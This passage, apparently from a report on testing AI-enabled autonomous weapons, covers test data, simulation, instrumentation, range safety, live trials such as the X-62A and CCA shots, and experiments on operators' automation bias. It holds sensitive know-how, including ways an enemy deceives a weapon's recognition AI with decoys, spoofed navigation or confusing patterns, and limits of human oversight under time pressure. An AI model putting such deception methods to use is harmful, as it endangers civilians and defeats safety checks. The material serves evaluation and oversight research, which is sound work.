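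Keeping the test images secret doesn't help much if they come from the same collection as the training images. If photographers took every picture of a launcher at one desert range in summer, the model may have learned to associate launchers with pale sand. Hidden pictures from that range would have the same sand, and the model would pass. The independent set therefore has to include conditions unlike the training data, such as snow, smoke, a different camera or a truck that doesn't appear in the training images. The manual suggests measuring how similar the test and training data are, which would also catch near-duplicates such as successive frames of one video.

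Testers should report the results on unusual images separately, because an overall average can hide poor performance on them. A model that gets 98 percent of 900 ordinary images right and 60 percent of 100 unusual ones still averages 94 percent. The 60 percent depends heavily on which unusual images the testers chose, so the failures are more useful as a list of known weaknesses than the percentage is as an estimate of performance in war.

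Test results also depend on the mix of vehicles. The manual calls for measures that include recall, the share of real launchers that the model finds, and precision, the share of its "launcher" labels that are correct. Suppose the model finds 95 percent of launchers and mislabels 2 percent of other vehicles. In a test with 500 of each, it labels 475 launchers correctly and 10 other vehicles wrongly, so its precision is 475/485, or 98 percent. In a valley with one launcher for every 500 other vehicles, the same model would produce about ten wrong labels for each correct one, and its precision would be about 9 percent. A commander who saw only the 98 percent figure would badly underestimate the risk to traffic in the valley.

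### Simulation and stand-in aircraft

In simulation, testers can automatically vary the light, weather and terrain. They can also alter the munition, for example by adding noise to its camera or making its controls sluggish. The guidebook recommends running the exact software the munition will use in flight, in a simulator the government owns, so that the developer does not supply both the munition and the simulator used to test it. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

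Testers check a simulator by comparing its results with those of real flights, including how much the results vary. A simulated munition and a real one might both miss by two metres on average, while the real one occasionally misses by 15. Those occasional misses could kill someone standing nearby, and comparing only the averages would not reveal them. When the simulator and the real flights disagree, the team has to correct the simulator and rerun the earlier tests that relied on it.

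Differences between simulations and real trials are normal. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major problems in the first AI-controlled flights of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, but found some differences from the simulated results. It considered these differences a reason to test such software in real aircraft.

The X-62A is a surrogate, a stand-in that carries the software until the intended aircraft is ready or safe to risk. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and engineers have switched its autonomy software in minutes between tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. A surrogate can also be as cheap as a hobbyist's foam model aeroplane. The guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics models to cheap small drones and then to a complex fighter such as the X-62A. But a surrogate has its own sensors, engine and turning circle, so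 success on it does not prove that the software will work on the weapon.

A mixed event puts real and simulated aircraft in the same scenario. Taylor (2026), in *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*, describes one held off California in December 2025. Autonomy software flew two target drones, which were connected to a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated enemy aircraft. The Navy could therefore test how the drones and a crewed jet would work together against an enemy without putting a real crewed jet near unproven software. The simulated enemies would have been limited to the tactics their programmers gave them.

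### Finding out why it failed

Suppose that in an inert trial the munition dives on a truck with dummies standing around it. The camera may have missed the dummies, the detector may have labelled them as poles, or the attack rule may have ignored them even though they were labelled correctly. The outcome on the range is the same in each case, but the first fault requires a better camera, the second more training for the detector, and the third a new rule.

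To tell these apart, engineers build recorders into the software, a practice the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation. A useful record would contain the image, every object the software detected, the labels and confidence it assigned, the state of the radio link, the rule it applied and the command it issued, all timestamped. The manual requires operational testers to collect data on perception, the logic that follows and the resulting action.

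The method can produce more data than a small team can handle. A record may show that the model was 97 percent confident in the label "launcher" but not why, and according to the guidebook, testers may need other tools to explain a learned model. A munition with a live warhead also destroys its own recorder when it explodes. Testers can instead recover the data from an inert munition, or have the live one transmit its data during the flight.

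### Deceiving the weapon

Testers also have to attack the weapon's AI as an enemy would. An enemy could deceive it during use, which the manual calls evasion, with something as simple as a wooden decoy launcher or a tarpaulin over a real one. A more technically skilled enemy could send false navigation signals or paint a pattern that confuses the detector.

An enemy can disguise a launcher as a lorry, which wastes the munition's flight, or make an ambulance look like a launcher, so that the munition kills the people inside and the enemy gets pictures to use as propaganda. Testers should score the two kinds of deception separately, because a weapon that resists 90 percent of all deceptions could still fail every one of the second kind.

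### Searching for the edge

Most test conditions are either easy or hopeless, and the most informative are those near the point where the output changes. Suppose a weapon's recognition model identifies a launcher with 40 percent of it under camouflage netting but not with 80 percent. Testers could try 60 percent, then 50 or 70 depending on the result, and keep halving the gap. After six runs they would know the point where recognition fails to within a percentage point. Testing every whole percentage in between would take 39 runs.

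Real searches involve many factors at once, such as netting, distance, sun angle and dust, so programs choose each new run from the results so far. They look for regions where the output changes fast, and for isolated results that differ sharply from their neighbours. Testers then test the weapon under those conditions on the range. The halving method assumes that recognition gets steadily worse as netting increases, but a learned model can succeed at 50 percent netting, fail at 55 and succeed again at 60. The search also runs mostly in simulation, so flights have to confirm that the limits it finds apply to the real weapon.

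### Approving one task at a time

Once testers know where the weapon works, they can recommend it for those conditions only. The guidebook compares this task-based certification to the way people earn qualifications in stages. Testers might first certify the munition to attack launchers in open desert by day with a working link, then at night, then without a link. They could refuse to certify it for towns until they had evidence from towns.

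This lets troops have a useful weapon earlier, and officials don't have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing. But three kinds of terrain, day or night, and a link or no link already make 12 combinations. A weapon that succeeds in the desert at night and in a town by day may still fail in a town at night. According to the guidebook, grading a complicated task also involves some subjective judgement.

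The comparison with people is a bit generous to machines. A newly qualified pilot who flies into unfamiliar weather usually knows it and turns back, but the munition may not detect that it has left the conditions in which it qualified. Somebody therefore has to enforce the limits through software restrictions or orders, and in a war there will be pressure to relax those limits.

### Keeping the trial safe

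According to the guidebook, tests of autonomous systems may often have to begin before anyone understands all the systems' hazards, because the tests are partly meant to find them. Those on the range are therefore among the first people an unknown fault can hurt.

The simplest protection is to keep people out of the area that the weapon could reach. For a shell that area is fairly small, but a munition that flies at 50 metres a second for half an hour can travel 90 kilometres. Few ranges could clear that much ground, so the team also needs a way to bring the munition down. If an observer takes five seconds to notice that it has crossed a set limit, the command takes one second and the munition glides for another ten, it will travel up to 800 metres past that limit. The limit must therefore be at least 800 metres inside the boundary of the cleared area.

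The stop control should have its own radio and power supply and should bypass the software under test, because a fault in that software could block the command. The munition should also come down if it loses contact with the stop control. Testers who want to see how the weapon behaves under jamming therefore have to jam its ordinary link and leave the safety link clear, so the trial cannot quite reproduce a battlefield where the enemy jams everything.

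Accidents in two US Navy trials in 2025 show why these precautions matter. On 23 June, at a marina in California, a drone boat under tow accelerated after an inadvertent command and capsized a support boat, throwing its captain into the water. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, the captain declined medical attention. In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. Reuters reported that while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat ran into the first one's side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave while the first lay motionless.

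Both accidents involved steering and control, not the choice of a target. A remote stop button would probably have been little use to the captain in June, who had no reason to expect the boat to move. Physically disconnecting the engine before a tow would be safer, and it requires no progress in AI. The July collision suggests another precaution that requires no progress in AI, which is to stop every other vehicle nearby when one fails until someone understands why.

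### The AI-flown fighter

The AI-flown X-62A made 21 test flights under a DARPA programme between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the systems and switch between AI programs. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over.

The team increased the danger in steps, from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Two jets closing at 500 metres a second would cover that distance in little more than a second, which is too short for any safety pilot to reliably notice and correct a mistake. The safety of the later flights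 therefore depended largely on the earlier, gentler ones.

The laboratory also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. That pace was impressive for a crewed aircraft, but it means that the flights tested a changing program. Even if the software had stayed the same, a takeover could still have been needed on up to 13 percent of flights, by the calculation in the previous section, despite none occurring in 21.

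Officials declined to say how often the AI beat the human pilots. The DARPA programme manager said the purpose was to show that they could safely test such software in air combat. The trials are good evidence that they could, but do not show much about how well the software fights. The trials also did not test target selection, because the test team supplied the opponent and the AI did not have to work out whether an unknown aircraft was hostile.

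### Who picked the target

The same distinction appears in most of the public record. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the Air Force expected the X-62A work to inform its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Both companies building these drones have fired a real missile from one, Anduril in July 2026 and General Atomics in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that each shot was at a digital target over the Mojave Desert rather than a real aircraft.

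The July shot followed the usual sequence of tests. Engineers first checked the drone's handling with inert weapons on board, then confirmed in a simulated environment that it carried out an operator's commands exactly. It fired only after both checks. In EIN Presswire's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human will decide on every release. A general quoted in the statement says that the drones can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

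Both statements can be true if the pilot chooses the target and the drone handles the steps of firing. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a type of aircraft, in which case the drone would be choosing the target. The missile shots can't show which meaning is right, because they are evidence about the launch and the data link, which have to work whoever chooses the target. Both drones are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, but the Air Force has told DefenseScoop that it will release only limited details.

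A Swedish trial in January 2026 included target selection. A small drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running AI from Scaleout Systems, flew over a snowy test range and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed the button to start it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not intervene.

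This flight shows that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence from detecting a target to attacking it, but not how reliably. By the same calculation as before, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. More informative testing would have included civilian lorries and decoys among the targets, many repeat flights, and published figures for how often the drone ranked the wrong object first. Because the drone stayed connected throughout, the flight also did not test what it would do after losing its link, which is the condition that most strengthens the case for such weapons.

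The US Army is testing similar recognition software at an earlier stage. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes models trained on pictures from a range of environments to find hidden or camouflaged targets. The Army has tried them with an operational unit and adjusted them in response to soldiers' comments, and it plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Soldiers' comments help fit a tool to a mission, but error rates from the Yuma test, if the Army publishes them, would be more useful for judging whether the software can distinguish a launcher from a drilling rig.

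### Testing again after an update

All these results are for one version of the software, so Directive 3000.09's retesting rules apply after every change. Under Section 3, testers are to use automated tools such as simulation for retesting whenever feasible, including to identify any new operating states.

Suppose the munition has six states: searching with a link, searching without one, approaching, diving, breaking off and returning. There are 30 possible moves from one state to another, many of which the software should never make. If engineers add a seventh state, in which the munition waits for people to leave, testers have 12 more moves to check, for a total of 42. They could do most of this checking overnight in simulation.

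A retrained recognition model is harder to deal with because it can change what the munition attacks without adding any states or transitions between them. The Department of Defense directive does not define "critical safety features". Recognition should count as one, but programme managers in a hurry could argue that the term covers only features such as the abort command and the area limit.

Average scores are a poor check on such a model. Suppose the old version labels 9,500 of 10,000 stored images correctly and the new one 9,600. The new version may have corrected 300 mistakes and introduced 200, and those 200 could include every picture of a school bus. Testers can run both versions on the same images and inspect every image the two label differently. The manual recommends this kind of comparison, called differential testing, among other methods.

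This system works less well when software is updated often. If developers release a version every week and a series of range flights takes six weeks, the results will be for software that is already several versions old. Most updates will then reach troops on the basis of automated tests and an argument that the earlier flight results still apply. That may be reasonable for a change to the map display, but it is much less so for a new launcher detector. A service could release detectors less often than other software, but it would then take longer to respond when the enemy started using a new decoy. The directive gives reasons for both slower and faster releases, since it also requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly.

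The hidden test data also become less useful each time testers explain why a version failed, because the developers learn something about the images. If the explanation is "drilling rigs", the developers will rightly add rigs to the training data, but rigs will then no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar objects. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, and with weekly updates it would have to grow quickly.

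### Enemies, civilians and rare events

Even careful testing cannot cover everything an enemy might do. Armed forces lack data on how their enemies will behave in a future war, and according to the guidebook, those enemies actively conceal their plans and mislead observers. The people who play the enemy on a range usually come from the same armed forces as the testers and have learned from similar manuals. Letting them cheat and rewarding them for defeating the weapon would make trials harder to pass, but they could still use only the tricks they think of.

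Testers also can't put real civilians under a diving munition. They can use heated dummies to test whether the camera detects people, but dummies can't reproduce how people behave. A person might run towards a truck to fetch a child, or come out of a house to see what the noise is. What people do in the last ten seconds may determine whether an attack kills them, and testers have to guess at these actions in simulation.

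Rare failures are the hardest problem, because few programmes can fly enough tests to encounter one by chance. Simulation can supply millions of flights, but only with the rare events that somebody has included in the model. The guidebook says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures occur very rarely, so it calls for testing to continue in service. Some faults will therefore first appear in combat, where the evidence is worst. If a munition loses its link and then destroys the wrong truck, there may be no recording of what it detected, and the side that launched it may never find out that anything went wrong.

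## Experiments on operators who supervise machines

If faults can go undetected in a weapon's trials, somebody has to catch them in use, and policy often gives that job to a supervising operator. The Patriot crews did it badly, but investigators of an accident can study only one crew on one occasion. In an experiment, researchers can give hundreds of people the same wrong advice and count how many follow it. That number seems to depend a great deal on whether people can check the advice themselves.

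### What testers measure

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a drilling rig because the screen labels it "launcher". In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite fault is disuse, or ignoring a machine that deserves more trust. Psychologists who study advice from software call this algorithm aversion. For example, a crew that has sat through ten false alarms may ignore the eleventh, which is for a real missile.

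Testers also measure the conditions that make such errors likely.

| Quality | What it means | Common measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | The mental effort that a task demands | NASA-TLX, a questionnaire completed after the task | An operator who has stopped checking may report an easy shift |
| Situation awareness | Noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next | Freeze-probe questions during a simulation | An operator may know the answer and still not act on it |
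| Calibrated trust | Reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand | How often operators accept right and wrong outputs | It needs enough machine errors to count |
| Strain and attention | How hard the body is working and where the eyes are looking | Heart rate, pupil size, eye tracking | A fast pulse may come from effort, fear or the stairs |

On NASA-TLX, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think the task went. For freeze-probe questions, testers stop the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask, for example, "Where is the munition?", "Is its link working?" and "What will it do if the link fails in the next minute?"

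To measure calibrated trust, testers have to count operators' acceptance of right and wrong labels separately, because the overall acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose a machine labels 95 of 100 trucks correctly, and two operators each accept 95 labels. The first rejects the five wrong ones. The second pays no attention and rejects five at random, so on average about 90 of the accepted labels are right and nearly five are wrong. Both operators' acceptance rates match the machine's reliability, but only the first operator is useful as a safeguard.

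Questionnaires are cheap and worth using, but people cannot report an error they did not notice, and their stated attitudes may be a poor predictor of what they will do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. The two groups had nearly the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), yet the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. Individual trust scores also did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

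The older scales that test pilots use to rate their workload are also poorly suited to aircraft with AI, because they assume that flying depends largely on a human pilot's skill and judgement. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reported that nobody had yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing such aircraft.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated drone missions, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one, for 0.65 seconds each. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant then answered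 again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants in half of the trials. When it disagreed, the students changed their answers 58 percent of the time and the online group 67 percent. In those cases, the students' accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent, and the online group's fell from 65 percent to 41 percent, which is below chance. Both groups reversed their decisions about firing at similar rates.

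The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 68 percent of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and made facial expressions, and in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A one-word label on a weapon's screen might therefore be about as persuasive. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more, so questionnaires about a particular machine can give some indication of how much people will defer to it.

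Few of these participants would have resembled trained operators, and the task was a memory test. Once the symbol had gone, they had no evidence left to examine, however long they took. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 percent, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right, so they had little chance of discovering that the robot's advice was useless. It was reasonable for them to defer to a partner that seemed competent. The experiments are good evidence that unsure people defer heavily, even about killing, but they don't reliably show how often a trained operator with a clear live picture would do so. The operator in the valley, with a blurred truck on the screen and a few seconds left, would be in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

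In one mildly reassuring result, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot's influence was less likely to lead them to attack than to stop them from attacking.

### Spotting aircraft in nine countries

In a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile using a guide to their features. After five practice rounds, participants did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for either ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after receiving it. In half of the rounds, they could check the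 advice for themselves.

Participants changed 23 percent of all their answers. Holbrook and colleagues reported much higher rates, but they counted only cases where the adviser disagreed with the participant. Random advice about a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half the time. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

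People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer on its advice. The estimated chance was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent in the middle of the range and 16 percent at the top. A short AI course could therefore make operators more trusting before further study made them more careful. However, the study compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake, so the results measure reliance on AI in general, not just automation bias.

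Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to prove the advice wrong, an estimated 8 percent of the cadets' answers changed to match it, compared with 18 percent of the public's.

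Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, but the groups also differed in nationality and how they were selected, and the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were common. Only an experiment that randomly assigned training to some cadets could settle whether training made the difference.

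The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the "extensively tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest. Operators can therefore treat a weapon's test record as a reason to stop checking it, even in conditions where nobody tested it.

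The study's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds is probably misleading as evidence of a serious problem with disuse. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, which would give about 524 rounds. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, where keeping the answer does not show aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They could not test errors of omission, because every chance to change an answer came with advice.

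### Deferring to people too

If people defer to a colleague as readily as to a machine, part of what looks like automation bias is ordinary advice-taking. The cadets at West Point showed no significant difference between AI and human advisers. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found the same after much longer contact. They had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human changed their answer.

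Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers, 28 changed them again when the same assistant then recommended protecting civilians. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured the assistant's influence, not the cadets' errors. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds without it.

A test of a weapon's interface should therefore include a human adviser for comparison. Otherwise, testers might redesign the screen to correct a habit that the screen does little to cause. Machine advice still carries an extra risk, because every copy of the system can make the same mistake at once.

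### What a second look is worth

Suppose an air-defence system is tracking 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. If it flags 99 percent of the hostile objects and 1 percent of the others, it will flag an average of 9.9 hostile objects and 9.9 non-hostile ones, so half of its flags will be wrong despite these low error rates.

An operator now reviews each flag before the system fires. With enough time, the operator catches 70 percent of the false flags and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true ones. Under time pressure, the operator catches only 35 percent of the false flags and still rejects 10 percent of the true ones.

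| | Wrong tracks attacked | Hostile tracks attacked | Hostile tracks missed | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| With an operator who has time | 3.0 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 25% |
| With a hurried operator | 6.4 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 42% |

The unhurried operator prevents about seven wrong attacks and lets one extra hostile track through. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the tracks are. It clearly is if the review spares airliners and misses a slow surveillance drone, but if it spares birds and misses a missile heading for a crowded ship, the crew might be safer without it. The hurried operator lets just as many extra hostile tracks through and prevents only half as many wrong attacks.

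Both arrangements have a human in the loop, so a safety case that recorded only the operator's presence would treat them as equal, although one results in attacks on more than twice as many wrong tracks as the other.

If engineers cut the machine's false-flag rate to 0.1 percent, only about one of its eleven flags would be false. Operators might then check less. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. But even if the catch rate fell to 35 percent, the team would attack only about 0.6 wrong tracks, compared with 3.0 for the careful operator with the worse machine. The weapon can therefore become safer even if automation bias gets worse. The danger is that an official will assume the old 70 percent catch rate still applies and expect half as many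 wrong attacks as there will be.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the reviewers' errors were independent. In that case, two reviewers who each caught 70 percent of false flags would together miss only 9 percent of them. If both look at the same blurred picture, and the second knows that the first approved the flag, they will miss many of the same errors.

### One person, several munitions

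The case for autonomous weapons partly depends on one operator supervising many of them. Robotics researchers call the rough upper limit fan-out, which is the time between a machine's requests for attention divided by the time each request takes. If each munition needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, one person could in theory handle 15. If the operator also needs 10 seconds to recall where the munition is searching and what it has found, the limit drops to 10.

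Even that is too optimistic when requests arrive at random. With eight munitions, when one needs a decision, there is a 38 percent chance that at least one other needs attention too. With 15, the chance is 62 percent. A 20-second wait may not matter while a munition circles, but it is too long during a ten-second dive. The number of munitions an operator can safely supervise therefore depends more on the shortest deadline than on the average workload.

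In combat, requests will also tend to arrive in clusters. If an enemy sets out a dozen decoys or starts jamming, every munition in the area may need its operator within the same half minute. A trial that spaced the requests evenly would not reproduce this.

The same pressure affects people who review targets at a desk. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used 20 people and the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If the number of targets is similar, each target gets about a hundredth as much staff time. Some of the original staff did clerical work that software does better, but a few of them might have noticed a mistake.

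### Taking over

When a munition's link returns with eight seconds left, the operator has to notice that it is back, understand what the munition is doing, decide, and send a command in time for it to work. None of the experiments above tested this. Participants answered a prepared question about one case at a time. Even with no time limit, many members of the public could not identify aircraft from a guide in practice rounds, so eight seconds looks short for identifying an unfamiliar truck.

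Testers can find out how much time operators need by restoring the link with 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds left and recording how many make the right decision. The speed of the first button press is a poor measure on its own, because an operator who approves everything immediately will look very quick. Testers could also ask freeze-probe questions just after the handover to check whether the operator knew what the munition was about to do.

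Removing the machine may not restore the operator's independent judgement either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments on a non-military classification task. In the third, people who had worked with a biased AI made no fewer errors after it was removed, and they carried its bias over to ambiguous cases. An operator who has spent months watching software label drilling rigs as launchers might keep making the same mistake when the software fails.

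### A test plan

A trial of the munition and its operators could start by varying three things.

| Condition | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each decision | 30 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Munitions per operator | 1 | 6 |
| Machine errors | 1 label in 5 is wrong | 1 label in 50 is wrong |

Rare errors count as harder because operators get out of the habit of looking for them. The three conditions make eight combinations, and testing all eight matters because an operator may cope with six munitions or with eight seconds but not with both together.

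Operators should know that the software can be wrong, as they would in service, but they should not be told when a false label is coming. Testers should also make the software fail to report a real launcher, to check for errors of omission. If an operator makes one decision every two minutes and one label in 50 is wrong, an error will appear only once every 100 minutes on average. Adding more errors would save time, but it would also keep operators alert and make them look better than they are, so at least some sessions need to be long and dull.

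This means that good data require many operators. If 30 operators each face one surprise error and 21 catch it, the measured catch rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 51 to 85 percent. Thirty operators in each condition would usually be enough to detect that time pressure had halved the catch rate, but too few to show which of two similar screens works better.

Trials should also cover cases where the operator fails to intervene or the intervention doesn't reach the weapon. A tester can ask an operator to stop responding, or block the abort command while the screen shows it as sent. The result depends on whether the weapon needs the operator's approval to fire or fires unless the operator vetoes it. An operator who switches between modes could easily forget which one is active, so testers should check what the weapon does, whether anyone else in the command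 post notices, and how long that takes.

Experimenters should give the same scenes to people working alone, the machine working alone, and people working with the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* gives a reason to use different people for the solo and joint trials, since those who have already worked with the machine may repeat its errors when working alone.

Testers cannot work out how well a human-AI team will do from how well the human and the AI do alone. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. They compared a human alone and an AI alone with several ways of sharing the work, such as giving the human a veto or letting the AI override the human when it was more confident. The teams' results did not always fall between those of the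 human and the AI. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines changed how well some arrangements did compared with others. The humans were also simulated, and followed simple rules such as becoming more suspicious after hitting a mine. The study is therefore a good argument for testing the whole team, but it cannot predict which arrangement would suit real soldiers.

The Department of Defense recommends that tests focus on different things at each level of human control. With a person in the loop, testers should check whether the interface explains the system's recommendation well enough for an informed decision. With a person on the loop, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. With nobody in the loop, they should check whether the weapon stays within what its commander intended. The department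 also wants tests to account for stress, workload and fatigue, and warns that its methods assume people respond fairly predictably, which they may not do under stress. Testers can reproduce fatigue by keeping operators awake, but they cannot ethically reproduce the stress of believing that a wrong decision will kill their friends.

Much of this testing can begin before the weapon exists, using a simulator and a draft of the operator's screen. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework.

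### Better supervisors or less reliance on them

One response to these findings is to improve the operator's training and tools. The West Point results give this some support, and a person who knows what a drilling rig looks like should be harder to mislead. A screen could show the evidence behind a label, warn that the object is unlike anything in the training images, or mark labels produced in conditions that testers never tried. Directive 3000.09 already requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but an operator may understand the interface and still not question what it shows.

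Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. This reduced overreliance in a study of meal planning. Their own experiments give some reason for doubt, because participants committed to an answer, with no time limit, before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first probably helps more when people can still examine the evidence after they get the advice.

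The other response is to stop counting on supervision where it doesn't work. If trials show that operators with eight seconds catch 35 percent of false labels, the safety case should use that figure, regardless of the standard in the training manual. If operators do no better than chance, the weapon should meet the standard for an unsupervised one. That would also make it harder to blame a nominal supervisor for an attack that hardly anyone could have stopped.

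Officials should probably improve the screen and the training first, then repeat the trials with new operators and use the new results to set limits on the weapon's use. If the training works, those limits would allow wider use. For the munition, the limits might be one operator for no more than three munitions and no approvals in the last ten seconds before impact.

Some weapons, such as a ship's defences against a salvo of missiles, could not meet any useful limit of this kind. The service would have to justify the automatic mode by the machine's own error rate, and keep airliners and friendly aircraft away from the ship while that mode is on.

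## Whether ethical and legal judgement can be tested

When nobody can stop a bad attack in time, someone has to show beforehand that the weapon will attack only when it should. There are still no established standards for testing against the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, and the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing acknowledges that the principles do not cover every ethical problem. It gives the example of a system that troops badly want for a coming operation. Testers have not tried the system in some of the conditions it will face, and it has already behaved in several unintended ways, but sending it now could save lives. The guidebook does not say whether sending it would be ethical.

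Testers can list the conditions they haven't tested, try to reproduce the faults, and recommend the system only for conditions in which it has worked. But testing can't determine how much danger to bystanders is acceptable, so someone still has to weigh that danger against the soldiers' lives the system might save.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Four rules of the law of war matter most here. Testers can measure part of what each rule requires, but someone has to judge the rest.

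| Rule | What it requires | What testers can measure | What someone has to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects | How often the software confuses soldiers with civilians, or tanks with lorries | Whether a farmer who carries a rifle is taking part in the fighting |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | How accurately it counts people near a target and predicts the blast | How many deaths the target is worth |
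| Precautions | Take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians | Whether it looks again before attacking and breaks off when people appear | How much extra risk or delay troops should accept |
| Surrender and wounds | Do not attack people who clearly surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, unless they fight on or try to escape | How often it detects raised hands or a white flag | How much benefit of the doubt to give an unclear gesture |

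*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models in simulated military command, similarly treats obedience to legal targeting rules and tolerance for civilian harm as separate questions.

Suppose a small armed drone is searching a trench for enemy fighters, with no link to its operator. Its camera picks up a fighter on the ground with a bleeding leg and a rifle within reach. The fighter raises one arm, which could be a surrender, a call for a medic or an attempt to grab the rifle. A soldier nearby could shout an order and see how the fighter responded. The drone can wait, but it may have no way to give an order or take a prisoner.

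*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, quotes two philosophers who doubt that engineers can automate distinction. Leonard Kahn of Loyola University argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant. Robert Sparrow of Monash University (who is unconnected to the Institute for Defense Analyses paper) adds that a machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians and still fail to identify which targets are legitimate, because that often depends on political context. For example, a militia that has just agreed to a truce looks the same as it did before.

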